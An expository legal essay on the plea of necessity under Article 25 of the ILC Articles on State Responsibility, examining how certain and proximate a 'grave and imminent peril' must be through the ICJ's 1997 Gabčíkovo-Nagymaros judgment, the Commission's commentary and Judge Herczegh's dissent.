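# Grave and imminent peril when catastrophic harm is uncertain or distant

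## What is the plea of necessity, and what must a state prove?

In international law, necessity is a plea that a state can raise after it has broken an obligation to another state. The state in effect concedes the breach but argues that it should not bear responsibility, because it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The peril requirement is hardest to apply when the danger is distant or experts disagree about whether it exists. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, faced such a case in 1997, when Hungary cited the ecological damage it feared to defend its decision to stop work on a system of dams on the Danube.

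### Obligation, breach and responsibility

An international obligation is a duty that a state owes to other states under international law. It may come from a treaty, a promise the state made on its own, or customary law, which consists of the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding. A state breaches an obligation when its act or failure to act does not conform to it. The legal consequences are called state responsibility. The responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, make full reparation for the injury, and keep performing the obligation it broke.

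The usual statement of these rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or ILC Articles. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 1947 to codify and develop international law. Primary rules set out what states owe each other, for instance on fishing or trade. The ILC Articles contain secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for breaking a primary rule and what it must then do.

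Some breaches do not lead to responsibility. The Commission lists six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", which work rather like defences or excuses in domestic law: consent, self-defence, countermeasures against another state's wrong, force majeure, distress and necessity. Consent requires the affected state, to which the invoking state owed the obligation, to have agreed to the act, and countermeasures require it to have done something wrong. Necessity requires neither. Distress covers an official who breaks a rule to save his own life or the lives of people in his care, whereas necessity concerns an essential interest of a whole state or of the international community. In force majeure, events leave the invoking state no choice, but a government that pleads necessity has weighed its obligation against another interest and chosen that interest, at the expense of a state that may be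 entirely innocent.

That explains much of the suspicion surrounding the plea. When Germany occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, its chancellor told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law, and the Commission treats the episode as perhaps the classic abuse. It therefore worded the rule in the negative, so that a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets a list of conditions. The state that complains of a breach bears the burden of proving responsibility, but once it shows conduct that conflicts with an obligation, the invoking state must justify or excuse that conduct. Often only the invoking state knows all the relevant facts.

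### The conditions of Article 25

Article 25 of the ILC Articles sets out the conditions for pleading necessity. They are cumulative, so a state must meet all of them. The invoking state is not the sole judge of whether it has done so. Manton (2016) observes in *Necessity in International Law* that a government will inevitably be the first judge of its own legal position, but a tribunal that later hears the dispute decides the matter for itself.

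A state invoking necessity must first show that it was protecting an essential interest. The Commission declined to define the term and left it to the circumstances of each case. The interest need not be the state's survival. The International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment along the Danube qualified. But in claims that foreign investors brought over Argentina's financial crisis at the start of the century, some arbitrators rejected the plea because the crisis had not threatened the country's existence. Manton argues that this confuses essential interests with existential ones. He would give states wide but not unlimited latitude to decide which of their interests are essential. In a case against Zimbabwe, an arbitral tribunal found that the occupation of farms by settlers and war veterans had endangered only the political survival of the government and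 its president, which was not an essential interest of the state.

A grave and imminent peril must have threatened that interest. A peril is a danger of harm that has not yet happened. Tribunals have given little attention to whether a peril is grave, but this requirement can rule out a plea, as a 1912 arbitration between Russia and the Ottoman Empire illustrates. The Ottoman government had delayed payment of about six million francs to Russian claimants and pleaded that its finances were desperate. In Manton's reading, the economic interest was real but the peril was not grave, because over the same period the Empire had borrowed at favourable rates and paid off a large part of its public debt, and so small a payment could hardly have endangered it.

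The Court takes "imminent," the harder word, to mean immediate or proximate, though a distant peril may also count if it is certain and inevitable. The invoking state must have established the peril based on what it could know when it acted. Fear that something might happen is not enough, though the Commission accepts that some uncertainty about the future may remain.

The breach must also have been the only way to protect the interest. If a lawful alternative existed, the plea fails, even if the alternative was more expensive or less convenient. The Commission counts co-operation among the alternatives, so a state worried about a fish stock may have to go through the regional fisheries body before it acts alone. The plea does not cover anything the state does beyond what is strictly necessary. The Commission's example of a last resort is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground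 off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters, and began to spill oil towards the English coast. After several other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The government offered no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and the failure of the other remedies, and no state protested.

The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected state or of the international community as a whole. The Commission explains that the interest the invoking state protects must outweigh the competing interests on a reasonable assessment, not merely in that state's own view. For example, a country could not plead necessity for a measure that saved its own harvest but left its neighbour without drinking water.

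A state cannot plead necessity in two situations. The first is when the obligation itself excludes the plea, expressly or by implication. Many rules on armed conflict do this, because states wrote them for emergencies and had already taken the pressures of an emergency into account. The second is when the state contributed to its own predicament. The Commission requires the contribution to be substantial, not just incidental or peripheral. This matters because almost any government has done something that made its crisis a little worse. Manton argues that several tribunals in the Argentine cases applied the condition on contribution and the "only way" condition so strictly that the plea became practically useless.

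Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and torture. Manton concludes that the same limit applies to the prohibition on the use of force, so states can plead necessity only for measures short of force, such as suspending a treaty project or refusing to pay a debt.

### From draft Article 33 to Article 25

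The 1997 judgment predates Article 25, so the Court applied Article 33 of an earlier draft, which the Commission had adopted on first reading in 1980 and which Hungary and Slovakia both accepted as the standard. Most of the later changes were modest. "Only means" became "only way". The 1980 draft protected an essential interest "of the State", while the final text refers to "an essential interest", so a state may now also act for the international community. The final text also requires that the breach not seriously impair the community's interests. The bar on excusing breaches of peremptory norms moved to a separate Article 26, which applies to all six circumstances. The words "grave and imminent peril" did not change, so what the Court wrote about them in 1997 carries over to Article 25.

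Extending the plea to the interests of the international community could matter a good deal for dangers that threaten everybody, but little state practice supports it. Manton finds one possible early example. In 1893 Russia banned sealing in part of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate the fur seals, though it may have been protecting its own economic interests. James Crawford, who guided the Commission's work on the final text, later acknowledged that the extension developed the law rather than recording existing law.

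The authority of Article 25 as a whole is also disputed. The ILC Articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only commended them to the attention of governments. They bind states to the extent that they reflect customary law, and in 1997 the Court declared that the conditions in draft Article 33 did so. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, points out that the Court cited only the Commission's draft for this and did not survey state practice. The Commission then relied on the Court's statement to support Article 25. Sloane finds this circularity troubling and regards the article as closer to new law than to a record of custom. Manton disagrees about the plea itself, which he finds has solid support in custom, but he also declines to treat the exact terms of Article 25 as authoritative in their own right. Sloane nevertheless reports that the Court and the investment tribunals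 assume that Article 25 is custom, so a government preparing a plea has to argue within its terms.

### What a successful plea achieves

A state that proves all of this is not responsible for the breach, but its obligation remains. In Hungary's case, the Court said that even a well-founded plea would not have shown that Hungary had complied with its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia, or that the treaty had ceased to bind it. A treaty may be dormant while the necessity lasts, but the duty to perform revives when the necessity ends, unless the parties have agreed to terminate the treaty. If the danger recedes gradually, the Commission expects the state to resume performance gradually too.

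The invoking state may also have to pay for material loss caused by its act, a question that Article 27 leaves open. The Commission thinks payment is a proper condition of the plea in certain cases, since a state could otherwise shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent one. It set no rule for when compensation is due or how much, and left the invoking state to reach agreement with the states affected. Hungary accepted from the start that necessity would not free it from its duty to compensate its partner. Compensation may therefore reduce the harm done when a government acts on a danger that never materialises, although it will not always make good the neighbour's loss.

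### Severity, probability, timing and evidence

Arguments about grave and imminent peril often go wrong because they confuse how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, how soon it would come, and how good the evidence is for the other three. An invented case helps to keep these apart. A city lies forty kilometres below an old dam that belongs to a neighbouring state upstream, and an inspector has found a crack in the dam. A treaty obliges the city's government to keep the river open to the neighbour's barges. The government wants to close the river and build a flood barrier across it, which would break the treaty.

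How bad a collapse would be depends on what lies in the path of the water. A flood that would drown the city is just as grave a harm whether the dam is about to burst or will stand for another century. Probability and timing are also separate from each other. Engineers might conclude that corrosion will almost certainly bring the wall down in about forty years if nobody repairs it, which makes the harm distant but nearly certain. Or they might conclude that there is a one in a hundred chance of the crack opening tonight, in which case the harm is unlikely but would come soon if it came at all.

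The quality of the evidence is distinct from the probability of harm, though the two are easily confused. The figure of one in a hundred could rest on two years of readings from sensors inside the wall or on somebody's guess from a photograph, and the government would know far more in the first case. Better evidence may also make the danger look smaller, since a thorough survey might show that the crack is harmless.

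In Article 25, "grave" covers severity and "imminent", in its everyday sense, covers timing. No word in the article refers separately to probability. The Court read it into "imminent", which it said goes far beyond mere possibility, and it addressed evidence by requiring that the peril be "duly established" at the relevant time. In practice, severity, timing, probability and evidence still affect one another. Manton notes that the nearer a peril is, the easier it becomes to show both that it is likely and that no other response is left. If the dam is not expected to fail for forty years, the city's government has ample time to negotiate a repair with its neighbour, and it will struggle to argue that closing the river was the only way.

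A government that calls the dam's collapse "uncertain" may mean either that engineers have measured the risk and found it low or that nobody has measured it. In the second case, an inspection can resolve the uncertainty if there is time for one before the dam fails.

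## What did the Court decide about Hungary's fears for the Danube?

When Hungary stopped work on the Danube dams in 1989, nobody had properly assessed the ecological damage they might do. Its government had reasons to worry, but its own scientists could not yet predict the effects. The International Court of Justice's decision in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) therefore depended on how much Hungary could show when it acted and what else it could have done.

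### The treaty and the events of 1989

Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty on 16 September 1977 to build dams, locks and power plants along about 200 kilometres of the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted to generate electricity, improve navigation and protect the banks against floods. They would share the costs and the power equally. They also agreed to protect nature and fishing, and to ensure that the works did not impair the river's water quality.

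The larger power plant was to be built at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia, on a canal bypassing about 30 kilometres of the river. A dam at Dunakiliti, on Hungarian territory, would divert the water into the canal. Hungary was to build a second dam with a smaller power plant at Nagymaros, upstream of Budapest and more than 100 kilometres below the point where the canal rejoined the river. The treaty described the project as a single and indivisible system, and neither state could drop its share without damaging the whole project.

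Work began in 1978. In 1983 the two governments agreed, on Hungary's initiative, to postpone the project by four years. On 6 February 1989, again on Hungary's initiative, they signed a protocol that brought the works forward by 15 months, so that the whole system would be running in 1994. By that spring the Dunakiliti dam was 90 per cent complete and the Gabčíkovo dam 85 per cent. At Nagymaros the builders had put up dykes and a coffer-dam (a temporary enclosure that keeps a construction site dry) but had not built any of the dam itself.

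Communist rule was ending in Hungary, and public criticism of the project was intense. On 13 May 1989, three months after the protocol, the government suspended work at Nagymaros and commissioned studies due by the end of July. Czechoslovakia protested at once. On 8 and 9 June Hungarian representatives assured it that Hungary would still finish its part of the Gabčíkovo works on time. But on 21 July the Hungarian government extended the suspension at Nagymaros to the end of October and also suspended work at Dunakiliti, where Hungary was preparing to close the riverbed. On 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros and kept work at Dunakiliti suspended.

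The two heads of government had met the day before and failed to agree. In a note of 30 October, Czechoslovakia confirmed the views it had expressed at that meeting and proposed an agreement on ecological guarantees. It was also willing to limit or exclude the way of running Gabčíkovo that worried Hungary most, and to allow 15 more months for Nagymaros so that Hungary could study the ecology. In return, Hungary would have to start preparing at once to close the river at Dunakiliti. If Hungary refused, Czechoslovakia would go ahead with a provisional solution of its own. Hungary replied in November with a draft treaty that dropped the Nagymaros dam, and it would not close the river until the two states had concluded the guarantees.

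They never reached agreement. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a dam further upstream, entirely on its own territory, under a plan known as Variant C. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty, and in October Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube and turned 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal. Slovakia took over the dispute when it became independent in January 1993, and that year it and Hungary jointly asked the Court to settle it. Their first question was whether Hungary had been entitled to suspend and then abandon its works in 1989, which Hungary defended essentially on the ground of necessity.

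### Why Hungary feared peak-mode operation

Most of the dangers Hungary described came from the plan to run Gabčíkovo in peak mode. The operators would hold water back and release it through the turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest, rather than use it as it arrived, as an ordinary river plant does. The planners expected this to be more profitable. It required a 60-square-kilometre reservoir at Dunakiliti to store the water and a dam at Nagymaros to even out the surges downstream.

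They also needed to divert nearly all the water from the natural channel. The two states' joint plan left as little as 50 cubic metres per second in the old riverbed, though the operators could raise this to 200 in the growing season and would supply the side-arms separately. In May 1989 the American group Ecologia and its Hungarian partner INFORT estimated that the diversion would cut the flow through the Szigetköz, the low-lying land between the main channel and a southern branch of the Danube, to between 1.5 and 7 per cent of its average. According to their study, which Hungary (1994) filed with the Court among its scientific annexes, 80 per cent of the fish spawning on the Hungarian Danube takes place in the Szigetköz.

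Hungary argued before the Court that groundwater levels would fall across most of the Szigetköz. The river had always fed the groundwater there, but the nearly empty channel would drain it instead, and only a stagnant reservoir and silted-up side-arms would replenish it. Over the long term, water quality would deteriorate, algae would thrive in the reservoir, and the plants and animals of the river and its flood plain would die out.

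At Nagymaros, Hungary expected mud to settle behind the dam and spoil the water in nearby wells, and the daily rise and fall of the river to damage aquatic habitats. Below the dam, it expected the current to erode the riverbed along Szentendre Island, just upstream of Budapest. The water level would then drop, reducing the yield of the bank-filtered wells that supplied two-thirds of the city's water. These wells stand beside the river and draw its water through gravel that cleans it, and this filtering layer might also shrink or disappear.

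Slovakia did not deny that the project could have caused ecological problems, but it said that engineers could largely have remedied them and that Hungary's account was far too pessimistic. The two states had never agreed on how Gabčíkovo would run in peak mode, and Slovakia said that Hungary's fears applied only to an extreme version of peak operation. The two states had changed the design several times since 1977 and could have changed it again, for instance by leaving more water in the old bed.

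### Whose science was better?

Both states filed extensive scientific evidence, and the judges spent four days on the river in April 1997. The Court did not decide which state had the stronger scientific case, because it could answer the legal question without doing so. Under the general test, Hungary had to prove that a real, grave and imminent peril existed in 1989 and that stopping work was the only possible response.

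The Court could settle much of this from facts that did not depend on the experts, such as the unfinished operating rules, and from what Hungary wrote at the time. On 24 June 1989, for example, Hungary's deputy prime minister told his Czechoslovak counterpart that an expert committee saw building the system as planned as an unacceptable risk. He added that "it cannot be stated either that the adverse impacts will ensue for certain", and that the committee wanted further long studies.

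The Court found only that Hungary had not proved its case. It did not find that the dams would have been safe, and it expressly left open how grave the dangers might have been. Still, a court can hardly find evidence insufficient without forming some view of it, and at one point the judges referred to their own "appreciation of the evidence".

### The reservoir above Nagymaros

The Court thought the dangers upstream of the Nagymaros dam were mostly long-term and, "above all", uncertain. How much mud settled and how far the water rose and fell each day would depend on how intensively the operators used peak mode. The joint plan said that Gabčíkovo would run mainly at peak times, but the two states had not settled the final operating rules and could approve them as late as a year after the system started. Hungary was in effect predicting the results of rules that did not yet exist. The Court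 found that Hungary had not proved that the reservoir would eventually have been a grave peril to the local environment.

The Court said that even if Hungary had proved the danger would eventually be grave, the danger would not have been imminent when Hungary suspended and then abandoned the works. The judges also treated the missing operating rules as relevant to imminence, since the harm depended on choices the two governments had yet to make.

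The Court named no specific remedy for this danger, though it later found in general terms that Hungary had other ways of responding at both sites. The obvious one was to negotiate the operating rules. Czechoslovakia's offer in October 1989 to restrict peak mode suggests that such talks had some chance, but the offer came only after Hungary had stopped work, and Hungary could reasonably wonder whether Czechoslovakia would have made it otherwise.

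### The riverbed below Nagymaros

The Court said that the threat to Budapest's wells could have appeared more serious and pressing than the other dangers. But contractors had dredged the riverbed near Szentendre for building materials before 1980, and the riverbed there had already reached the depth that the treaty required. The peril had therefore largely materialised years earlier, so Hungary could not blame it entirely on the project.

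This finding concerns causation more than doubt. It does not fully rule out the harm Hungary feared, because a dam could in principle keep eroding a bed that dredging had already lowered, and a well field that has lost part of its yield may be less able to withstand further loss. The Court did not separately examine how soon such erosion would have begun, but included the riverbed in its general conclusion that the perils at both sites were neither sufficiently established nor imminent.

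The Court was much more specific about alternatives, which it considered assuming Hungary was right about the risk. Hungary could have tipped gravel into the river below the dam at regular intervals to replace what the current carried away. If necessary, it could also have treated river water to supply Budapest. Both states accepted that treatment was possible. It would clearly have cost more, but the Court said that this did not decide the matter.

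The second remedy, a treatment plant, would have maintained the capital's supply of drinking water without saving the wells. It answers Hungary's case only if that supply was the sole interest at stake. If Hungary was also entitled to protect the natural filter beneath the riverbank, the plant would have been compensation for losing it. The Court did not discuss this difference, and the gravel would have protected both interests if it had worked.

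### The Gabčíkovo sector

Here Hungary feared ecological harm to the water in the Dunakiliti reservoir, the groundwater beneath the Szigetköz, and the wildlife that depended on both. The Court again considered the peril long-term and, more importantly, uncertain. It relied heavily on the expert committee's June 1989 report and noted that Hungary accepted that the Danube's water had generally improved over the previous twenty years.

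On imminence, Hungary had acknowledged that the damage would come mainly from fairly slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. The works were unfinished in July 1989, and Hungary had promised just a month earlier to continue them. The Court found it difficult to see the peril, however grave it might have been, as "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'" in 1989. The word "therefore" links imminence to certainty, so for a slow danger like this one, Hungary's lack of proof was also the reason it lost on imminence.

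Hungary also had some control over the water. The Dunakiliti dam stood on its territory, and Hungary could have built works to regulate the flow in the old riverbed and the side-arms. Under Article 14 of the treaty, either state could take more water than the joint plan allowed if it accepted a smaller share of the electricity, so Hungary could have taken more water for the Szigetköz.

The Court said only that Hungary "seemed" able to control the distribution of water at least partially. The Ecologia study in Hungary's own annexes gives this some support. It expected the design of the Dunakiliti dam to permit substantial releases, and it considered carefully timed releases the best way to protect the river forest and its aquatic life. More water would probably have reduced the damage considerably, but the study still expected a major net loss of forest along the river and warned that no measures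 could restore the true river fish to the stretch beneath the reservoir.

### The Academy's report of June 1989

The report that did so much harm to Hungary's case came from a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The government had asked the committee about the environmental effects of building or cancelling the Nagymaros dam, and it reported on 23 June 1989, six weeks after work there stopped. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably forecast the ecological effects without at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was completed. It also said that the designers had not properly considered the environment, and that the effects "cannot be evaluated" because measurements and calculations were lacking.

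The Court quoted these passages and said that the report showed no awareness of an authenticated peril, not even of one that would inevitably materialise in the long term. Parts of the full report, which Hungary annexed to its written case, are less tentative. The committee wrote that a decline in water quality was unavoidable once the Dunakiliti reservoir filled, because an intensive growth of algae was "inevitable". It called a significant degradation of plant and animal communities "definite". Directly after the concluding paragraphs that the Court quoted, it warned that the greatest risk was to drinking water and that the deterioration of the Danube jeopardised the living conditions of three million people.

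The Court mentioned none of this, and its description of the report was too sweeping. It is doubtful that a fuller reading would have helped Hungary. The committee was sure that algae would grow and habitats would suffer, but it did not say how bad the results would be. Its experts disagreed about Budapest's wells, where the harm would have been worst. Some thought that cancelling the Nagymaros dam would benefit the wells, and others thought that the system did not damage them at all. The committee was alarmed about how severe some effects might be, but it did not claim that a catastrophe was certain.

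The committee called for five years of monitoring. On the February 1989 timetable, the system would start running in 1994, so a forecast that the committee would trust could hardly have arrived before 1999. Hungary would have had to finish the works to get the evidence against finishing them. The Court quoted the passage as a sign that the peril was unproven, but it did not discuss what a state should do when proof of a danger can come only after the act it wants to prevent.

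The Court's findings on alternatives supply part of an answer. Slow processes leave time to watch for damage, and if groundwater in the Szigetköz had started to fall, Hungary could have released more water at Dunakiliti. This approach works for harm that operators can reverse but works poorly for the loss of species, and the committee had warned that a sudden change could permanently wipe out genetic variety in wild plants and animals.

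A finished dam is also hard to leave idle. In February 1991 the Czechoslovak president called the project a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument which is against nature", but said the difficulty was that the Gabčíkovo plant already existed. The Court accepted that by 1992 leaving the system unused would have caused considerable financial losses and perhaps serious environmental problems.

Some of what Hungary did not know in 1989, however, could have been learned before the water rose. The committee counted 340 studies that the planners had commissioned on the Danube dams and found that only 24 dealt with water quality, biology or ecology, and that those 24 had not answered the questions put to them. It also found the earthquake research inadequate. The design values came from a 1965 expert meeting that had not covered the Nagymaros area, and a modern geological survey could have improved them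 before anyone built a dam there.

### Hungary's own contribution

The Court also found that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about, which would have defeated its plea even if it had proved everything else. When Hungary signed the treaty in 1977, both countries had already carried out many technical studies, and the Court presumed that Hungary knew what was then known about the risks. Hungary answered that those studies had been inadequate. In his dissenting opinion, *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, Herczegh (1997) found it surprising that the Court treated the risks Hungary listed in 1989 as already known when Hungary signed, yet still uncertain.

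The Court also pointed to Hungary's conduct after 1977. In 1983 Hungary asked to slow the work down, mainly for economic reasons and secondarily for ecological ones. In 1989, when by its own account scientific knowledge had advanced considerably, it asked to speed the work up, then stopped three months later. The judges acknowledged that the country was going through profound changes and that its government may have found it unusually hard to reconcile the competing views, but they concluded that Hungary had contributed to the crisis "by act or omission".

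Signing the treaty is a weak basis for this finding. If agreeing to a joint project counted as contribution, no party could ever plead necessity over dangers that the project creates. The protocol of February 1989 is a stronger basis, and papers in Hungary's annexes strengthen it further. In 1981 a working group of the Academy had found no agricultural or environmental reason to question the project. But in December 1983 the Academy's leadership advised that the plan had not considered the ecological effects in detail and called for a comprehensive assessment within two years. The 1989 committee judged the assessment that followed in 1985 imperfect and contradictory. So when Hungary asked to speed up construction, it had known for five years that important work was missing.

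The plea failed because Hungary had not sufficiently established the perils, the perils were not imminent, Hungary had other means of dealing with them, and it had contributed to the situation. Any one of these grounds would have been enough, so better ecological forecasts alone would not have changed the outcome. The Court added that the negotiations under way in 1989 might have led to a review of the project and more time, without the need to abandon it. The Court did not need to decide whether stopping the works had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia.

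Hungary was therefore not entitled to suspend and later abandon its share of the works. The Court also held that Czechoslovakia's Variant C went beyond what the treaty allowed. On 25 September 1997, the International Court of Justice announced that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had both broken their obligations, and called on Hungary and Slovakia to carry out the 1977 treaty while taking account of changes since 1989.

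## How certain must a distant harm be to count as imminent?

The International Court of Justice explained what it meant by a grave and imminent peril in paragraph 54 of its judgment, before it considered either dam. Most of the paragraph sets a strict but unsurprising test, but near the end the Court allowed that a peril might be imminent even if the harm lies far in the future. Lawyers can read its wording as requiring either near-certainty or good evidence, and the two readings would lead to very different results for a government worried about a slow or unlikely disaster.

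### The steps of paragraph 54

The Court began with Hungary's statements in 1989, when officials had repeatedly spoken of their "uncertainties" about the dams' ecological effects and pressed for new studies. It said that such uncertainties, however serious, could not alone establish that a peril objectively existed. A dam may be safe even if a government doesn't know whether it is.

The Court then said that the word "peril" evokes the idea of risk, which distinguishes it from material damage. A state therefore does not have to wait for damage to occur before it acts. But the mere apprehension of a possible peril is not enough. The peril must be "duly established at the relevant point in time", which is when the state acted. Later discoveries cannot justify a government's decision to act on a hunch, and by the same logic they should not count against a government whose careful forecast turned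 out to be wrong.

The Court also said that imminence means the same as immediacy or proximity and "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". This definition mixes timing with probability. Older practice had stressed urgency. The International Law Commission cites advice given to the British government in 1832, after Portugal had taken British subjects' property to supply its troops despite a treaty. The adviser accepted that necessity could justify this, but only if the necessity was "imminent and urgent".

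The Court then added that a tribunal might still treat a long-term peril as imminent once a state had established that its realization, "however far off it might be", was no less "certain and inevitable" for being distant. Manton finds this contradictory, because a long-term peril is the opposite of a proximate one. In his view, the Court kept the word "imminent" but in effect required likelihood instead of proximity.

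The sentence is more guarded than that criticism suggests. The Court described one way in which a distant peril might qualify, without saying that such a peril always would or that there was no other way. A later tribunal could also treat the sentence as a passing remark, because it did not decide the case. Hungary had not proved a certain long-term harm and lost on several other grounds as well. Still, the Court had the idea in mind when it read the Hungarian Academy's report and found no sign of inevitable long-term harm. The Commission later quoted the sentence in its commentary on Article 25, so a government preparing a plea can hardly ignore it.

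In paragraph 56, the Court doubted that the peril in the Gabčíkovo sector was "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'", which makes certainty part of imminence. But the word "sufficiently" implies that less than complete certainty can be enough.

In paragraph 55 the Court said that even if the evidence had shown that the reservoir above Nagymaros would "ultimately" have been a grave peril, the peril would not have been imminent in 1989. The apparent conflict with the long-term peril sentence can be resolved by distinguishing the peril from the harm. That sentence is about a peril that already exists but whose harm lies far off. At Nagymaros the Court was imagining proof that a peril would arise one day, under operating rules that the two governments had not yet written. On this view a state cannot plead necessity merely because it may be in danger later.

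### Certain harm or well-proved danger?

On the strict reading, the harm itself must be practically certain unless the state acts. The wording of the long-term peril sentence supports this, because it requires the "realization" of the peril to be certain and inevitable, and a risk is realized when the damage happens. There is also a practical reason to be strict. Distant dangers are easy to allege and hard to disprove, and a state that pleads necessity makes an innocent neighbour bear some of the burden. If a peril no longer has to be near, some other requirement must screen out weak claims.

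On the evidence-based reading, the state must clearly establish the danger, but some uncertainty about the outcome may remain. This reading rests mainly on paragraphs 15 and 16 of the Commission's commentary. Paragraph 15 closely follows the Court in requiring that the peril be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible" and imminent "in the sense of proximate". The Commission then qualifies this with the sentence on long-term peril.

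In paragraph 16, the Commission again rejects a peril that is "merely apprehended or contingent". But it recognises that in matters such as conservation or the safety of large structures, informed experts may disagree about whether there is a peril, how grave or imminent it is, and whether other remedies exist. It concludes that "a measure of uncertainty about the future does not necessarily disqualify a State" if the peril is "clearly established" on the evidence reasonably available at the time.

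Manton suggests that "clearly" may contradict the rest of the sentence, since uncertain science can hardly establish anything clearly. The difficulty arises partly because the Commission uses "peril" in two senses within the same paragraph. When it writes that the peril "will not yet have occurred", it must mean the harm. When it asks for a clearly established peril, it can mean the danger, and a danger can be clear while its outcome is uncertain, as when a surveyor is sure that a cliff is unstable but doesn't know whether it will fall this winter.

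The commentary does not settle which reading is right for distant harms. It keeps the sentence on long-term peril in paragraph 15 and does not say that paragraph 16 relaxes it. One could therefore accept some uncertainty about a near harm and still require practical certainty about a remote one. But the Commission's examples in paragraph 16 are conservation and large structures, where dangers often develop slowly. Those would be odd examples if the tolerance for uncertainty applied only to harm that was about to happen.

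### Where the Commission's wording came from

The tolerant language goes back to James Crawford, who as the Commission's Special Rapporteur was responsible for proposing and explaining draft articles. He had been one of Hungary's counsel in the case before the Court. Two other members of the Commission, Václav Mikulka and Alain Pellet, had appeared for Slovakia.

In his second report, of 1999, which Manton quotes, Crawford reasoned that the peril by definition has not yet occurred when a state acts, so nobody can require the state to prove that the peril "would *certainly* have occurred otherwise". His point has force against a demand for complete certainty, because if the state acts in time and succeeds, the harm never happens and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Manton takes Crawford's reasoning to expose a logical flaw in the Court's judgment. That seems too strong,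 because people can be practically certain of some future events, such as that a reservoir will silt up if sediment keeps flowing in and nobody removes it.

Crawford thought the Court "plainly right" that the invoking state is not the sole judge of necessity and that scientific uncertainty does not by itself establish a peril. He added that some scientific uncertainty should not disqualify a state from invoking necessity if the state had established the peril on the evidence reasonably available at the time, such as evidence from "a proper risk assessment procedure".

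The Commission kept most of this but made it slightly less favourable to states. Crawford had written that uncertainty should not disqualify a state, and the Commission wrote in the final commentary that it does not "necessarily" do so. The Commission also changed "established" to "clearly established" and removed the example of a risk assessment, which is a pity, because governments could have used it to see what sort of evidence to prepare. But it broadened the passage by dropping the word "scientific", so the passage can also cover doubts about matters such as the course of a financial crisis.

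Crawford also considered a much looser text for the article, which Manton reproduces. It might have allowed a state to succeed by showing that, on the best information it could get, nobody could reasonably rule out the peril. Crawford thought the arguments for and against this precautionary approach were "rather evenly balanced", but he left the article unchanged because he wanted to keep the plea tightly limited and could deal with uncertainty in the commentary.

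Governments seem to have had little influence on the wording. The United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission* (2001) summarises their debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in the autumn of 2000. It records a view that the plea of necessity must be very limited to avoid abuse, and a suggestion that the Commission clarify the term "essential interest". Neither comment concerned imminence or certainty. The wish for a narrow plea may help explain why the Commission added "clearly", but the summary contains no direct evidence of that.

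### Judge Herczegh and Budapest's water

In his dissent, Herczegh applied the sentence on long-term peril to Budapest's drinking water and concluded that Hungary had met its test. He defined a grave peril as a "strong likelihood that detrimental effects and very extensive damage will occur". His definition makes probability part of the meaning of "grave", whereas the Court had considered it under "imminent".

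Budapest had two million people, a fifth of Hungary's population, and drew most of its water from more than 500 wells on Szentendre Island. The water needed no purification. Dredging in the two branches of the Danube around the island had already done serious damage. The city's water services warned of the damage, the dredging ended in 1980, and the riverbed began to recover. For the Court, the dredging meant that much of the harm had happened before there was any dam. Herczegh treated it more as evidence of what the dam would do, because he expected the dam to erode the riverbed in the same way.

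Herczegh also cited Slovakia's explanation, in its own pleadings, that dams in Germany and Austria held back sediment the Danube used to carry downstream, and that the "hungry water" below them had eroded the riverbed in the Slovak section. He argued that a dam at Nagymaros would inevitably do the same at Szentendre. He summed up his position with a Latin phrase meaning that the event was certain but its date was not. Nobody could say what percentage of their output the wells would lose, or whether this would take five years or ten, but he was sure that the quantity and quality of the water would fall in the relatively near future.

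Herczegh equated a grave and imminent peril with a "certain and inevitable" one, so he was not asking for a more lenient test. He thought the Court had failed to draw the obvious conclusion from its own definition.

Herczegh explains persuasively how the erosion would happen, but his account of how bad it would be is less persuasive. Slovakia accepted that the wells would become less effective but denied that they would be lost entirely, and the Academy's experts had disagreed about whether the system would harm Budapest's wells at all. Herczegh wrote of a catastrophic situation for the capital, but even if some decline was certain, that does not show that a catastrophic decline was. A state has to prove that a grave harm is likely, and it cannot do this by proving only that a smaller harm is certain.

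Some of Herczegh's evidence also came too late. He relied on a European Communities working group report, which Slovakia had quoted, but it dated from November 1993, four years after Hungary stopped work. Hungary could perhaps have documented the effects of the Austrian dams, which were decades old, but it needed to have done so by 1989. Herczegh also argued that since the Court saw no point in 1997 in building the Nagymaros dam, it should not have been built in 1989 either. But the Court's reason was that both states had since given up peak-mode operation, which has little bearing on what Hungary could prove in 1989.

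Herczegh was equally firm on the other conditions. He thought it unrealistic to replace the eroded riverbed with gravel, since the two branches around the island were together 1,000 metres wide and 70 kilometres long. Purifying river water for two million people was possible but enormously expensive. Since cost alone does not rule out a remedy, Herczegh argued that such measures would have radically transformed Hungary's obligations under the treaty. He saw no serious harm to Czechoslovakia's essential interests, because the Gabčíkovo plant ran normally in 1997 without a dam at Nagymaros. As for Hungary's own contribution, he thought finishing the dam would have made matters far worse.

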